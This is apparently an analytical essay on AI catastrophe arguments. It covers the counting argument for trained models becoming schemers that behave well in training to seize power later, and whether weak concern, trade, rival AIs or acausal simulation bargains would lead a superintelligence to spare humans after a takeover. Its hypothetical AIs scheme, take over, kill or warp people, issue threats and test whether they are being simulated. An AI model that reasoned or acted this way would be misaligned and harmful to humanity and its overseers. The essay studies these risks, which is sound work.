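
Agents that are easy to please choose the first position, and agents that are hard to please choose the second. We need to know how common each kind is to predict which position a random agent would choose.

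An agent's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would then do better by trying to gain that power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would greatly harm those prospects. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world of many competing powers. His analysis therefore supports the argument most strongly where premise 5 is close to true. He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

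### Goals weighted by simplicity

A goal that assigns an unrelated value to every arrangement of atoms would take an enormous amount of information to write down. Another way to choose a random goal is to weight each one in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal whose shortest description is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight.

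Simple goals look more like making paperclips. Many of them depend only on the number of one kind of thing, which makes premise 2 true. That number has no natural upper limit, so premise 3 is true too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply directly to an agent that adds up such a count across regions. Some simple goals are harmless, such as changing as little as possible, but weighting goals by simplicity still supports the argument better than drawing them evenly does. An agent with evenly drawn goals cares about every detail of the world and has no general reason to want more energy or matter.

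However, the length of a description depends on the language. Describing a human in the vocabulary of physics would take a vast number of bits. A system trained on human writing may already have a concept of a human, and "what this person wants" might be nearly as short in its internal language as "a diamond". The goal of giving people what they want would get about a thousandth of the weight of the diamond goal if its description were ten bits longer, and practically none if it were a million bits longer.

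Thorstad also argues that designers could easily go badly wrong if they had to write human values out as a formula, but that language models already show considerable moral understanding. This makes it plausible that human values could have a fairly short description. It doesn't show that a system will adopt them, since it could represent human values without pursuing them. Other goals, such as "what people say they want" or "what makes people press the approval button", may have equally short descriptions.

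### Goals close to human values

Goals like these are close to what designers want, so the argument needs a reason why close isn't good enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the goal shaping it lacked just one part of human values. He imagined a mind with every human value except boredom. Such a mind might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on proxy goals describe a similar loss.

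A goal can be humane in most respects and still favour a world without humans. A system might value happy, free and curious minds but not care what they are made of. If an artificial mind could have an equally good life on a hundredth of the power a human body uses, the energy for each human could support 100 such minds. A system short of energy would keep the human only if it valued that life more than 100 artificial ones. As long as nobody can build such minds, the same actions serve this goal and an ordinary humane one.

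Extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal can still produce good outcomes. Suppose outcomes are scored by the system's goal and by human standards, and that both sets of scores follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.9. The best of a million random outcomes by the system's goal is about 4.9 standard deviations above average by that goal and, on average, about 4.4 above by human standards. With a random goal, which has a correlation of zero, the chosen outcome is expected to be only average by human standards. In this model, a slightly wrong goal is nearly as good as the right one and much better than a random one. But the model assumes that the correlation stays the same at the extremes, and it may not. In the example of the artificial minds, the two goals agree about everything people have experienced so far and disagree only when a new technology arrives.

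The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the step from "slightly wrong" to "as good as random" in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The argument is that extreme optimisation magnifies small differences, so the best world by one standard may be almost worthless by another. Carlsmith noted that the same reasoning applies between people. Any two humans might still have slightly different values after long reflection, and each would then have to regard the other's ideal future as little better than paperclips. He has doubts about the step, and this consequence is a good reason to share them, though it doesn't refute the step, because no human has ever had the power to optimise the universe.

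Thorstad argues that writers move too quickly from some misalignment to catastrophic misalignment. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal but no obvious reason to disempower anyone. It would have such a reason only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that the amount it could get outweighed the harm.

An error that looks small can have the second effect if extra units never lose their value. Suppose each cup of tea adds a millionth of a point, and everything else about human life adds at most 1,000 points. More than a billion cups then outweigh all the rest. (Such a system would at least need people to drink the tea.)

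### Goals produced by training

A long list of deadly goals doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we randomly reassigned the values that person places on the four outcomes, most of the results would favour a crime. But a decent person is unlikely to commit one, because upbringing and character don't assign values at random.

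Turner and colleagues would expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if they knew nothing else about it, but they similarly concede that AI designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Later work, including *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. This makes the theory's agents more realistic, but a result about most reward settings still doesn't predict which one a developer will choose.

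*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, is the best-known attack on such reasoning. Its main target is an argument in Carlsmith's 2023 report on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. According to that argument, far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for the reasons its designers intended, so training will probably produce a schemer.

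Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Yet trained networks often succeed on new examples, because training strongly favours some functions over others. They also doubted that a network has a separate slot that training fills with one of many possible goals.

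Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the critique counted the wrong things. A function that memorises its training data and behaves erratically elsewhere needs a long description, so a count weighted by simplicity correctly predicts that networks generalise. The same count could still favour schemers if their goals are simple. This preserves a form of the counting argument, but its defenders must then show which goals are simple for a neural network, which can't be determined from the number of possible goals.

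Carlsmith's report also contains a looser version of the argument, which doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. If many goals would produce the behaviour that training rewards, and we have no strong evidence about which one training selects, we should give some real probability to the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't support any particular probability, let alone near-certainty.

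The success of neural networks on new examples is also weaker evidence about their goals than it first appears, because researchers usually test a network on examples similar to its training data, where several goals may lead to identical behaviour. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but also learned to value collecting keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He replies that the agent was very simple, and that broader training leaves less room for such mistakes.

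The agent's mistake was also far from random. It learned to pursue keys because keys had been useful for the task its designers set. Errors of this kind suggest that trained goals will be related to the intended ones, and so quite unlike goals picked at random from all possible arrangements of atoms. Whether such a goal would be safe for a strong optimiser to pursue depends on what the goal leaves out and on whether the system could ever have enough of what it pursues.

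## Would a small amount of concern for humans be enough to save them?

Training might produce a goal that includes, among many other things, a weak preference that people go on living. A powerful system would probably have to give up less than a billionth of the resources within its reach to keep the Earth habitable, so even a very weak preference could lead it to spare humanity. This may be the strongest objection to the argument. Someone who makes it can accept that a wholly indifferent optimiser would destroy people and still reject premise 2, that the goal gives humans no weight.

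Christiano made the case in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought the dispute depended on whether an AI would care a tiny amount about humanity, and complained that Soares had never addressed this. The forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?* (2024) described the disagreement as unresolved and called for a more explicit debate.

### How much concern is enough?

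Suppose a system's score is the share of the available resources that it uses for its main goal, plus k points if humans survive. If keeping humans alive lowers that share from 1 to 1 − f, the system spares them when

(1 − f) + k > 1, or more simply k > f.

Christiano guessed that f is between a billionth and a trillionth. The table shows how three levels of concern would turn out at each end of his range.

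| Value placed on human survival, k | If sparing humans loses a billionth | If sparing humans loses a trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (a millionth) | Spares them | Spares them |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Takes their resources | Spares them |
| 10⁻¹³ | Takes their resources | Takes their resources |

These amounts are tiny by human standards. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, which makes a billionth about $100,000. He thought most societies would spend much more than a trillionth on many things, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or showing respect to gods few people believe in.

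However, a preference that sounds strong can still be tiny as a share of everything the system could have. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses, and expected it to slow its industry down to keep people alive. But killing eight billion people would lose it only as many points as eight million stars would bring in. If it could reach 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, eight million stars would be about four parts in 10¹⁵ of the total. The expansion of the universe would carry that many out of reach in about 14 minutes, so a longer delay would lose the AI more points than killing everyone.

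*The title is reasonable* (2025), a forum post defending Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar objection. It argues that an AI would lose many galaxies' worth of resources if it didn't boil the oceans as fast as possible, so it would have to be "pretty actively nice" to hold back. "Many" is an exaggeration unless the delay lasts for years, but by Ord's figures even a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, which is some 25 billion stars.

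Whether a small amount of concern would save humans depends on the form it takes. In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano measured an agent's kindness roughly by the fraction of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. A budget of this kind grows with the AI's resources. If the AI instead gives each life and each star a fixed value and adds them up, its concern for eight billion people matters less as more stars come within reach.

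### Where the concern might come from

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and Christiano estimated that they would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures. Anyone confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth must expect it to be a million times less kind. Humans evolved this kindness without anyone trying to produce it. Selection against it is also very weak, since giving up a trillionth of one's resources hardly affects one's success.

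He also expected training to leave AI systems with messy preferences. Suppose, for example, that an AI has a million equally weighted preferences, each with a one in 100,000 chance of favouring human survival. If the chances are independent, the probability that none favours human survival is about one in 22,000. A single preference that did would carry a millionth of the total weight, a thousand times what is needed to outweigh a loss of a billionth. But preferences from the same training process are unlikely to be independent. If some feature of that process excluded concern for humans, having a million preferences would not make such concern any more likely.

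Soares and Yudkowsky think human kindness depends on details that AI systems won't share. Yudkowsky explains kindness partly by our ancestors' need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict each other. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that if such details were different in a very different mind, people probably wouldn't recognise the result as niceness. Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes makes kindness less surprising, because other minds would have their own lists. AI systems, for example, learn to imitate people and to do what people like. But he accepted that training continues as an AI becomes more intelligent, and that enough training in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

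Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. They doubt that an AI would acquire preferences from whatever concepts appear in its training data. People do something like this, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if an AI did start with such a preference, they wouldn't expect the preference to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

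One species is a small sample, and neither side has a tested theory of how such weak preferences form. This uncertainty weakens Soares and Yudkowsky's argument more than Christiano's, because theirs requires the preference to be almost certainly absent, while his requires only a fair chance that an AI would have it.

### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, who won't send a stranger $77 of his $170 billion, is meant to show only that someone won't give away even a very small share of their wealth unless they want to. He added to the essay that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that the point depends almost entirely on those words. Christiano's case is different because it concerns an AI that does want to spare humans, if only slightly.

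Another passage in the essay is more relevant to his case. If Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Similarly, an AI that gave each cause a billionth of its resources could support at most a billion causes. Vague benevolence towards everything would therefore not protect humans unless something made them stand out from the other things the AI could support.

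Commenters on the essay thought that humans do stand out. One noted that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who predicted that so rich a man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he chose the causes, and that sending money to the reader wasn't one of them. But the AI wouldn't have to pick humans out from billions of others. If everyone on Earth asked Arnault for $77, the total would be about $600 billion, more than he has, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. People would also be asking to keep something they already have, and the AI has to decide what happens to them anyway, since they live on matter that it controls.

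One commenter answered with a story in which humans beg a future model, GPT-100, to spare the Earth. The model asks why it should, when GPT-99, GPT-98 and all its other predecessors would then want an Earth too. It adds that humans did little to preserve the Neanderthals or the many harmless species they drove extinct, and that a simulation of people in 1999 would suit its research better. Another commenter objected that humans are at least the species that started AI. Christiano similarly thought there were many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it and dealt with it. This makes humans a less arbitrary cause than a stranger's request for $77, though the AI could still care about them in a way they wouldn't want.

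### Caring in the right way

In the *Transcript* of a 2023 question session with the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity, but he thought that making it care that much was basically the same problem as making it care completely. He compared this to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. By the same reasoning, Soares thinks slight concern is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment.

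The comparison works well for a developer who tries to give an AI human values, but less well for concern that arises without anyone designing it, as it did in humans. It also assumes that even a little concern requires everything that full alignment requires. Creating a future that people would find wonderful may require all of that, but keeping them alive and leaving them alone may require much less.

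In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that giving an AI some human-like values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might also count nearly all life forms equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as examples, not predictions.

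The examples support the claim that slight concern would probably not lead to a good future. They are weaker evidence that slight concern would fail to keep people alive, because humans who have to live by the values of the 2020s are still alive.

Christiano thought the idea of a narrow target was misleading. When people try to help a creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they usually try something else, and an AI with even a slight respect for human wishes could learn that humans don't want to die. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI that decided to preserve humanity would have no reason to do it badly with the resources it set aside. This addresses the worry that the AI might be incompetent, but not the worry that it might skilfully pursue something slightly different from what people want.

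Soares replied to Christiano that people might agree to each of a series of changes and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI with a more or less random goal would keep existing people and warp them, instead of killing them.

### Altered and artificial humans

Even people who love nature might change it a great deal if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a technologically mature humanity would get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least stop parasites from causing agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them. According to *The title is reasonable*, their book points out that people keep dogs as pets, not wolves, and invites readers to imagine a similar transformation of humans.

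The inequality can be extended to include substitutes. Let q be how well an outcome satisfies the AI's concern, with q = 1 for the present human population. The AI chooses the outcome with the highest value of kq − f. If a substitute takes up almost no resources, the AI prefers it to real people whenever

q > 1 − f/k,

where f is what the AI loses by keeping the real people. Suppose f is a billionth. An AI with k at two billionths would accept a substitute that was only a little more than half as satisfying. If k were a millionth, the substitute would have to be more than 99.9 per cent as satisfying. So stronger concern protects people against cheap, poor substitutes, but no amount of it protects them if the AI finds the substitute better than the original.

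One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave an example of how this could happen. Other things being equal, an AI might prefer a world with one more happy human in it. But it might most value one particular computation in the human brain, and given a free hand it would cover the world with chips that performed only that computation. Soares described a similar outcome in a parable, reprinted in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* An AI fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" perform dances with nobody there to watch. The dances satisfy drives the AI acquired in training.

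These examples assume that the AI cares about a type of thing, but Christiano had in mind concern for particular creatures. He thought that people care a little about what actual cows want, rather than just liking how cows look and being happy to replace them with better-looking objects. An AI that cared about existing people in this way would not want to replace them with substitutes. Critics expect that an AI that thought carefully about its values would see no reason to favour existing minds over others it could create. People have not settled that question in their own ethics, so it is very uncertain where an AI's reflection would lead.

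### What slight concern might preserve

An AI that cared about real people could still leave them in very different conditions. The table compares the three ways of keeping them that Greenblatt discusses, with his rough estimates of what each would require.

| What the AI keeps | Share of resources it gives up | If k is a billionth | If k is a trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Probably under a billionth | Probably enough | Enough only if the delay is under about two days |
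| People in shelters | Less than for the environment | Enough | Uncertain |
| People's minds, run as software | Perhaps a trillionth or less | Enough | Borderline |

An AI with enough resources to preserve the whole Earth might not do so. If it cared only that human minds continued, it would scan them all and use the planet for its main goal. People would keep the Earth only if the AI cared about the Earth, or about their wish to stay on it. Greenblatt counts scanning as survival only for those who would accept it on reflection. He also counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, changes their preferences so much that they become extremely different.

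Keeping people in shelters would take little power. A trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 terawatts, nearly five times the 80 terawatts of light needed to grow food for everyone. Most of the AI's loss would come from building the shelters, moving eight billion people into them, and holding back industry until this was done. One commenter pointed out that an AI willing to spend a dollar on someone's survival would not help them once machines began taking the Earth apart. Air and food would then be expensive manufactured goods, and a dollar would not buy a place in a space habitat.

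The AI might also keep only some people alive. Soares noted that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. An AI that regarded humans the same way could keep only a few thousand. That would prevent extinction, but nearly everyone would still die.

### When slight concern would fail

Greenblatt thinks that very slight concern for humans could often be enough to keep them alive while the AI's industry expanded, but he lists exceptions, one of which is an impatient AI. Concern that would easily lead an AI to accept losing a billionth of what it could achieve would be too weak if the AI regarded a month's delay as losing more than a millionth. An AI would reach that level by discounting the future at only about 0.0012 per cent a year. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make a takeover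 less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from one and has more reason to accept a deal with humans. That is true of very impatient AIs, but a discount rate of 0.0012 per cent would hardly reduce the appeal of a takeover.

Competition between AI systems could greatly increase what one of them loses by protecting humans. Suppose two equal rivals double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival is then twice as large, so its own share falls from a half to a third. If the shares stay fixed after that, it has lost a sixth of everything there is to win, and slight concern for humans would not come close to justifying that loss. Greenblatt's condition also requires that the rivals fail to coordinate, since they could otherwise agree to slow down together.

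An AI that cared only slightly about humans might also neglect them. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of fulfilling tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Arranging them takes attention and effort, even when the task itself is easy. He thinks an AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better placed to deal with such details, and that neglect is plausible but unlikely. Human behaviour is Christiano's main evidence that minds have many weak preferences, but it is also Greenblatt's evidence that they often fail to act on them.

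Slight concern is also unlikely to protect people during an AI takeover. Suppose killing most of humanity would raise the AI's chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent. Sparing people would then reduce its expected gains by a hundredth of everything it could win, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt thinks only much stronger concern, perhaps as one of the AI's main priorities, would greatly reduce such deaths.

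### Preferences against humans

The argument that a tiny preference for human survival could save everyone also implies that a tiny preference against it could kill everyone, even if the AI had no use for their resources. Christiano included both possibilities when he said that tiny preferences would decide the outcome. This weakens the argument from messy preferences. If each of the million preferences in the earlier example was as likely to count against human survival as for it, the AI would be as likely to be hostile overall as friendly.

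Training probably makes AI systems more inclined to help people than to harm them, because that is what developers reward. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an AI might be more likely to come to care about things people speak of fondly. They say that without such a bias, it would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven.

Greenblatt thinks active motives to kill people are unlikely but possible. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it could end up with odd preferences about them. He also mentions that an AI might harm people, or threaten to, in order to influence another powerful agent that cares about them. Such outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people who suggest AIs might keep humans alive rarely also mention this danger.

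Greenblatt thinks hostility is unlikely because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up caring about something less specific than the fate of the people now living. But the same reflection could remove a slight preference for keeping those people alive.

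## Would trade, rival AIs or outside powers protect humans?

An AI with no concern for people would still keep them alive if doing so served its goal. People might do useful work for it, rival AIs might enforce rules that protected them, or some distant power might reward it for sparing them. These are all objections to premise 4, that the resources humans depend on are worth more to the system than what it would lose by taking them. Even a small reward could be enough. If keeping the Earth habitable would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, the reward would only have to be worth more than that fraction.

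### Comparative advantage

The economic case for trade rests on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours of labour and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, each batch takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

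| | Hours without trade | Output with trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 25 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 hotdogs, no buns | 45 |

Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hotdogs, and both countries get what they want with less work. Both gain from trading two buns for each hotdog because Freedonia would have to give up 2.25 buns to make an extra hotdog itself, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5.

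Yudkowsky disputes the guarantee that the law seems to offer if we put an AI in Freedonia's place and humanity in Sylvania's, which is that people can earn a living however far the AI pulls ahead. He replies that the calculation assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. It also leaves out conquest. Freedonia gains one hour from trade, so it would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that saved it three hours, after allowing for the effort. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas. Europeans could have traded peacefully and left the Native Americans their land, but Native American labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was.

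Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion from their model, in which an agent trades only while trade yields more than force or other means. They use it to answer Hall and Waser, who had earlier argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because cooperation benefits them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Trade therefore protects people while premise 5, that nothing can stop the system, is false.

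People could also starve without conquest, because the law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that workers earn enough to live on. At the 1 per cent efficiency assumed earlier for crops, feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that converted a third of that light would supply 3.3 kilowatts of electricity. If a machine could do the person's job on 100 watts, the same sunlight would run 33 machines, and the AI would lose by using it to grow food unless the person did more work than all 33.

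This happened to the horses in Soares's example. After the car arrived, they could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Yudkowsky compares the hope of buying sunlight from a superintelligence to a plan to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. The plan works only if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77 and can't get one for less from anyone else.

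### Ants, and better trading partners

People who dismiss trade with a superintelligence often say that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that they are wrong about why. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or carrying glue to cracks in a wall. We can't get these services by force, since all we can do to ants is kill them and take their dirt and crumbs.

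Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean up crumbs. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, so she guesses a wage of $5. She calculates from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that a colony moves around 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. The trade fails because we can't tell the ants what we want or what we would pay, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle would disappear.

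Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that leaving a house would get them a plate of honey and save them from slaughter, both sides would gain. This is Grace's best point, because it doesn't require humans to be better than machines at anything. But it does require that humans have somewhere to go. People who agreed to move would still need light, air and food, and an AI with uses for all the matter and energy in reach would compare the permanent loss of those resources with the effort of killing people once.

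Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas humans may eventually have no such advantage over AI. She adds that AI could become very powerful before that happens, so people might still be useful for some niche tasks for a while.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to Grace, Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI will take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that doesn't ask for payment. He compares people to cows, which survive partly because nobody yet knows how to reassemble their parts into something more useful. If cultured meat succeeds, he suggests, the number of cows might fall sharply too.

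Grace and Soares are largely describing different periods. Grace is right that powerless creatures can be worth paying, but her argument gives no reason to expect the payments to continue once there is a cheaper substitute, as Soares correctly points out. People could try to bargain for a permanent guarantee while they were still useful, but an indifferent AI would keep its promise only if breaking it later would leave the AI worse off. Other AIs might be able to punish it for breaking the promise.

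### Several AIs

Soares usually writes about a single AI that controls everything. One commenter on his post agreed with his conclusion in that case but thought the case unlikely. With several AIs, each might need the others' cooperation and have reason to keep a reputation for honest dealing. A paperclip maximiser that could own factories and enforce contracts might get more paperclips by buying them than by stealing them and being punished.

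If the same rules covered human property, even a very weak threat of punishment would protect it. Suppose an AI could gain a billionth of all resources by seizing the Earth, but would lose a tenth of them if property rights broke down generally. It should leave the Earth alone if seizing it had more than a one in 100 million chance of causing that breakdown.

However, the AIs could write the rules without us. Another commenter replied that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and the gains from dismantling the biosphere, leaving humanity out of the negotiations. A third compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still took over other people's countries. This commenter thought it quite plausible that there would be several competing groups of AIs, but expected them to look like a single AI to humans. Others objected that AIs might find it as hard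 to coordinate with each other as with people, and that humans with AI tools could take part in the bargaining. Property rules are therefore most likely to protect people if human and AI property are hard to separate, for example because the same courts and contracts cover both.

Rivalry between AIs also creates a danger to humans that would not exist with a single AI. In his comment on the post, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that works a few days faster hardly increases the total resources that AIs can collect, but it can greatly increase its own share of them.

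If two equal rivals double their industry every month, as in the earlier example, an AI that pauses for two days to avoid poisoning the atmosphere would reduce its final share from 50 to 48.8 per cent. A two-day delay for the whole of civilisation loses only about a trillionth of the reachable galaxies, so competition makes the loss about ten billion times as large. AIs at war might also seize resources from people to win, and Christiano expects that weaker systems might threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats.

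Very intelligent AIs might still fight each other instead of agreeing on the outcome, even though war wastes resources. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that after a war, both sides can see that some peaceful settlement would have been better for them, but each had to choose its strategy before it knew how the other would act.

For example, an AI could split everything evenly with a rival or demand 70 per cent. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival will give in and a 20 per cent chance that it will fight. A fight would destroy a tenth of everything, and each side would expect to end up with 45 per cent. The demand is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 65 per cent on average, so the AI makes it, despite the one in five chance of a war that would leave both sides worse off than an even split.

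Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people would lose any protection that rivalry between AIs might have given them, but the AI would also have no rival to race against.

### Aliens who might pay

An AI that had beaten every rival on Earth might still meet other powers in space. In the comments on his post, Soares accepts that it is plausible the AI would scan human brains before destroying them and later sell the recordings to aliens. Storing the recordings would take very few resources, so even a small expected payment would make it worthwhile. One commenter asks why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, and suggests that there may be many alien civilisations, so some might care even if most didn't.

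This is poor protection for people. The AI could sell recordings without keeping anybody alive, and buyers who wanted a specimen might not need all eight billion people. The AI would also have to wait a very long time to make a sale. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest civilisation expanding through space is probably at least 100 million light years away, because a closer one would already have taken the Earth. An impatient AI would give almost no weight to a sale so far in the future.

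The buyers might also be unkind. Soares notes that aliens could want human minds for their own purposes and alter them to suit. He counts all such outcomes as death, and observes that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers. But another commenter thought alien buyers were plausible enough that we should expect an AI to keep humans alive if doing so took very few resources. A buyer would presumably value living people at least as much as recordings of them, although keeping people alive for millions of years would take far more resources than storing recordings.

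### Rewards from worlds where people succeed

The most speculative proposals rely on acausal trade, in which parties that never meet or communicate each predict what the other would do and act on that prediction. Similarly, two people might each leave a gift for a stranger because they expect the stranger to do the same. In Matolcsi's version, an AI's reward for sparing humans would come from human civilisations that managed to build a safe superintelligence.

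Such a civilisation would run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. When an AI took over in one of them, the simulators would watch what it did next. If it left people free and permanently changed its own code so that it would never harm them, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed people, or first tried to find out whether its world was real, the most it could expect would be a server to run on.

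A real AI that had just taken over the real Earth would not know which situation it was in. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. By sparing people, a paperclip maximiser gains ten planets with probability p and gives up one planet with probability 1 − p, so it should spare them if

10p > 1 − p,

which means that p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Once it has changed its code, people remain safe even if it later discovers that its world is real.

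Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom discussed a form of it in *Superintelligence*. Soares had argued against several versions, saying that people today can't build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence and that a well-designed agent would not give in to threats. Matolcsi replies that the simulators in his proposal would have the resources of many galaxies and need only fool a young AI, and that they would offer a reward rather than threaten punishment.

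One planet is too low an estimate of what the AI would lose, because Ord's figures show that a delay to its expansion matters far more. Matolcsi recognises this and puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million, allowing for alien civilisations that might occupy space first. He thinks enough people would want to save their counterparts in other worlds that a successful humanity could easily set aside a ten-millionth of its resources for such payments.

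### Would anyone pay?

Wei Dai, a commenter on Matolcsi's post, objected that nothing people do today can bind their far more powerful descendants. He compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. Dai was not convinced, arguing that descendants who valued every extra planet would regard even that share as a real sacrifice.

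Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that an AI could run simulations too. After winning, it could create huge numbers of young AIs in simulated worlds where ignoring humans carried no penalty, so that its earlier self would expect to be in one of those. He doubted that the number of simulations should affect a good decision-maker at all, and thought the decision should depend on the chance that humans would have won and how much they would offer in return. Matolcsi largely agreed about ideal agents, but thought the first AI to take over might reason less perfectly and be influenced by the number of simulations. He added that the AI would have to offer more than humanity would, as well as run simulations, and that some people would give far more than one planet to save the Earth.

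Without the simulations, the proposal is a bargain between worlds. Let r be the combined weight of the worlds where humans succeed, relative to those where the AI wins. If the successful worlds pay a share a of their resources and the AI loses a share f by sparing people, the AI comes out ahead when

ra > f.

If a is a ten-millionth and f is a billionth, r must be more than a hundredth. If the successful worlds gave up everything they had, r could be as low as a billionth.

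Soares thinks r could be far lower than that. He treats the worlds as branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the atomic scale split history. Nearly all the branches from here could end the same way, even if success and failure seem equally likely to us because we don't know enough. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, r is 2⁻⁷⁵, and the survivors could hardly get one star for the losers by trading everything they owned.

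Matolcsi found this figure hard to believe. Chance decides who falls ill, who is born and who has a car accident, and he argued that if so much luck could barely change the odds, Soares's years of safety work could barely change them either. Soares replied that he might, without knowing it, live in a world where his work matters, and that the outcome could still be settled by facts nobody has discovered. He agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, since they could change which people were born.

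Humanity survives in more of the branches that split from ours decades ago, but people there would also have vastly more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours. People in branches that split recently would remember us, but very few of them may have survived. Soares adds that would-be rescuers would face competition. For example, an AI that had taken over in another branch might offer two planets' worth of paperclips for one planet's worth of staples.

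Greenblatt thought the bargain could survive these objections, because a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would probably be enough to keep people from being killed. Christiano also thinks such arguments are strong when the amounts are small. He mentions a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own kindness as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are being kind to what it values. Soares says this has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely. Nobody knows how to measure r. An AI that gave no weight to events in other branches would have no reason to accept the bargain, however large r was.

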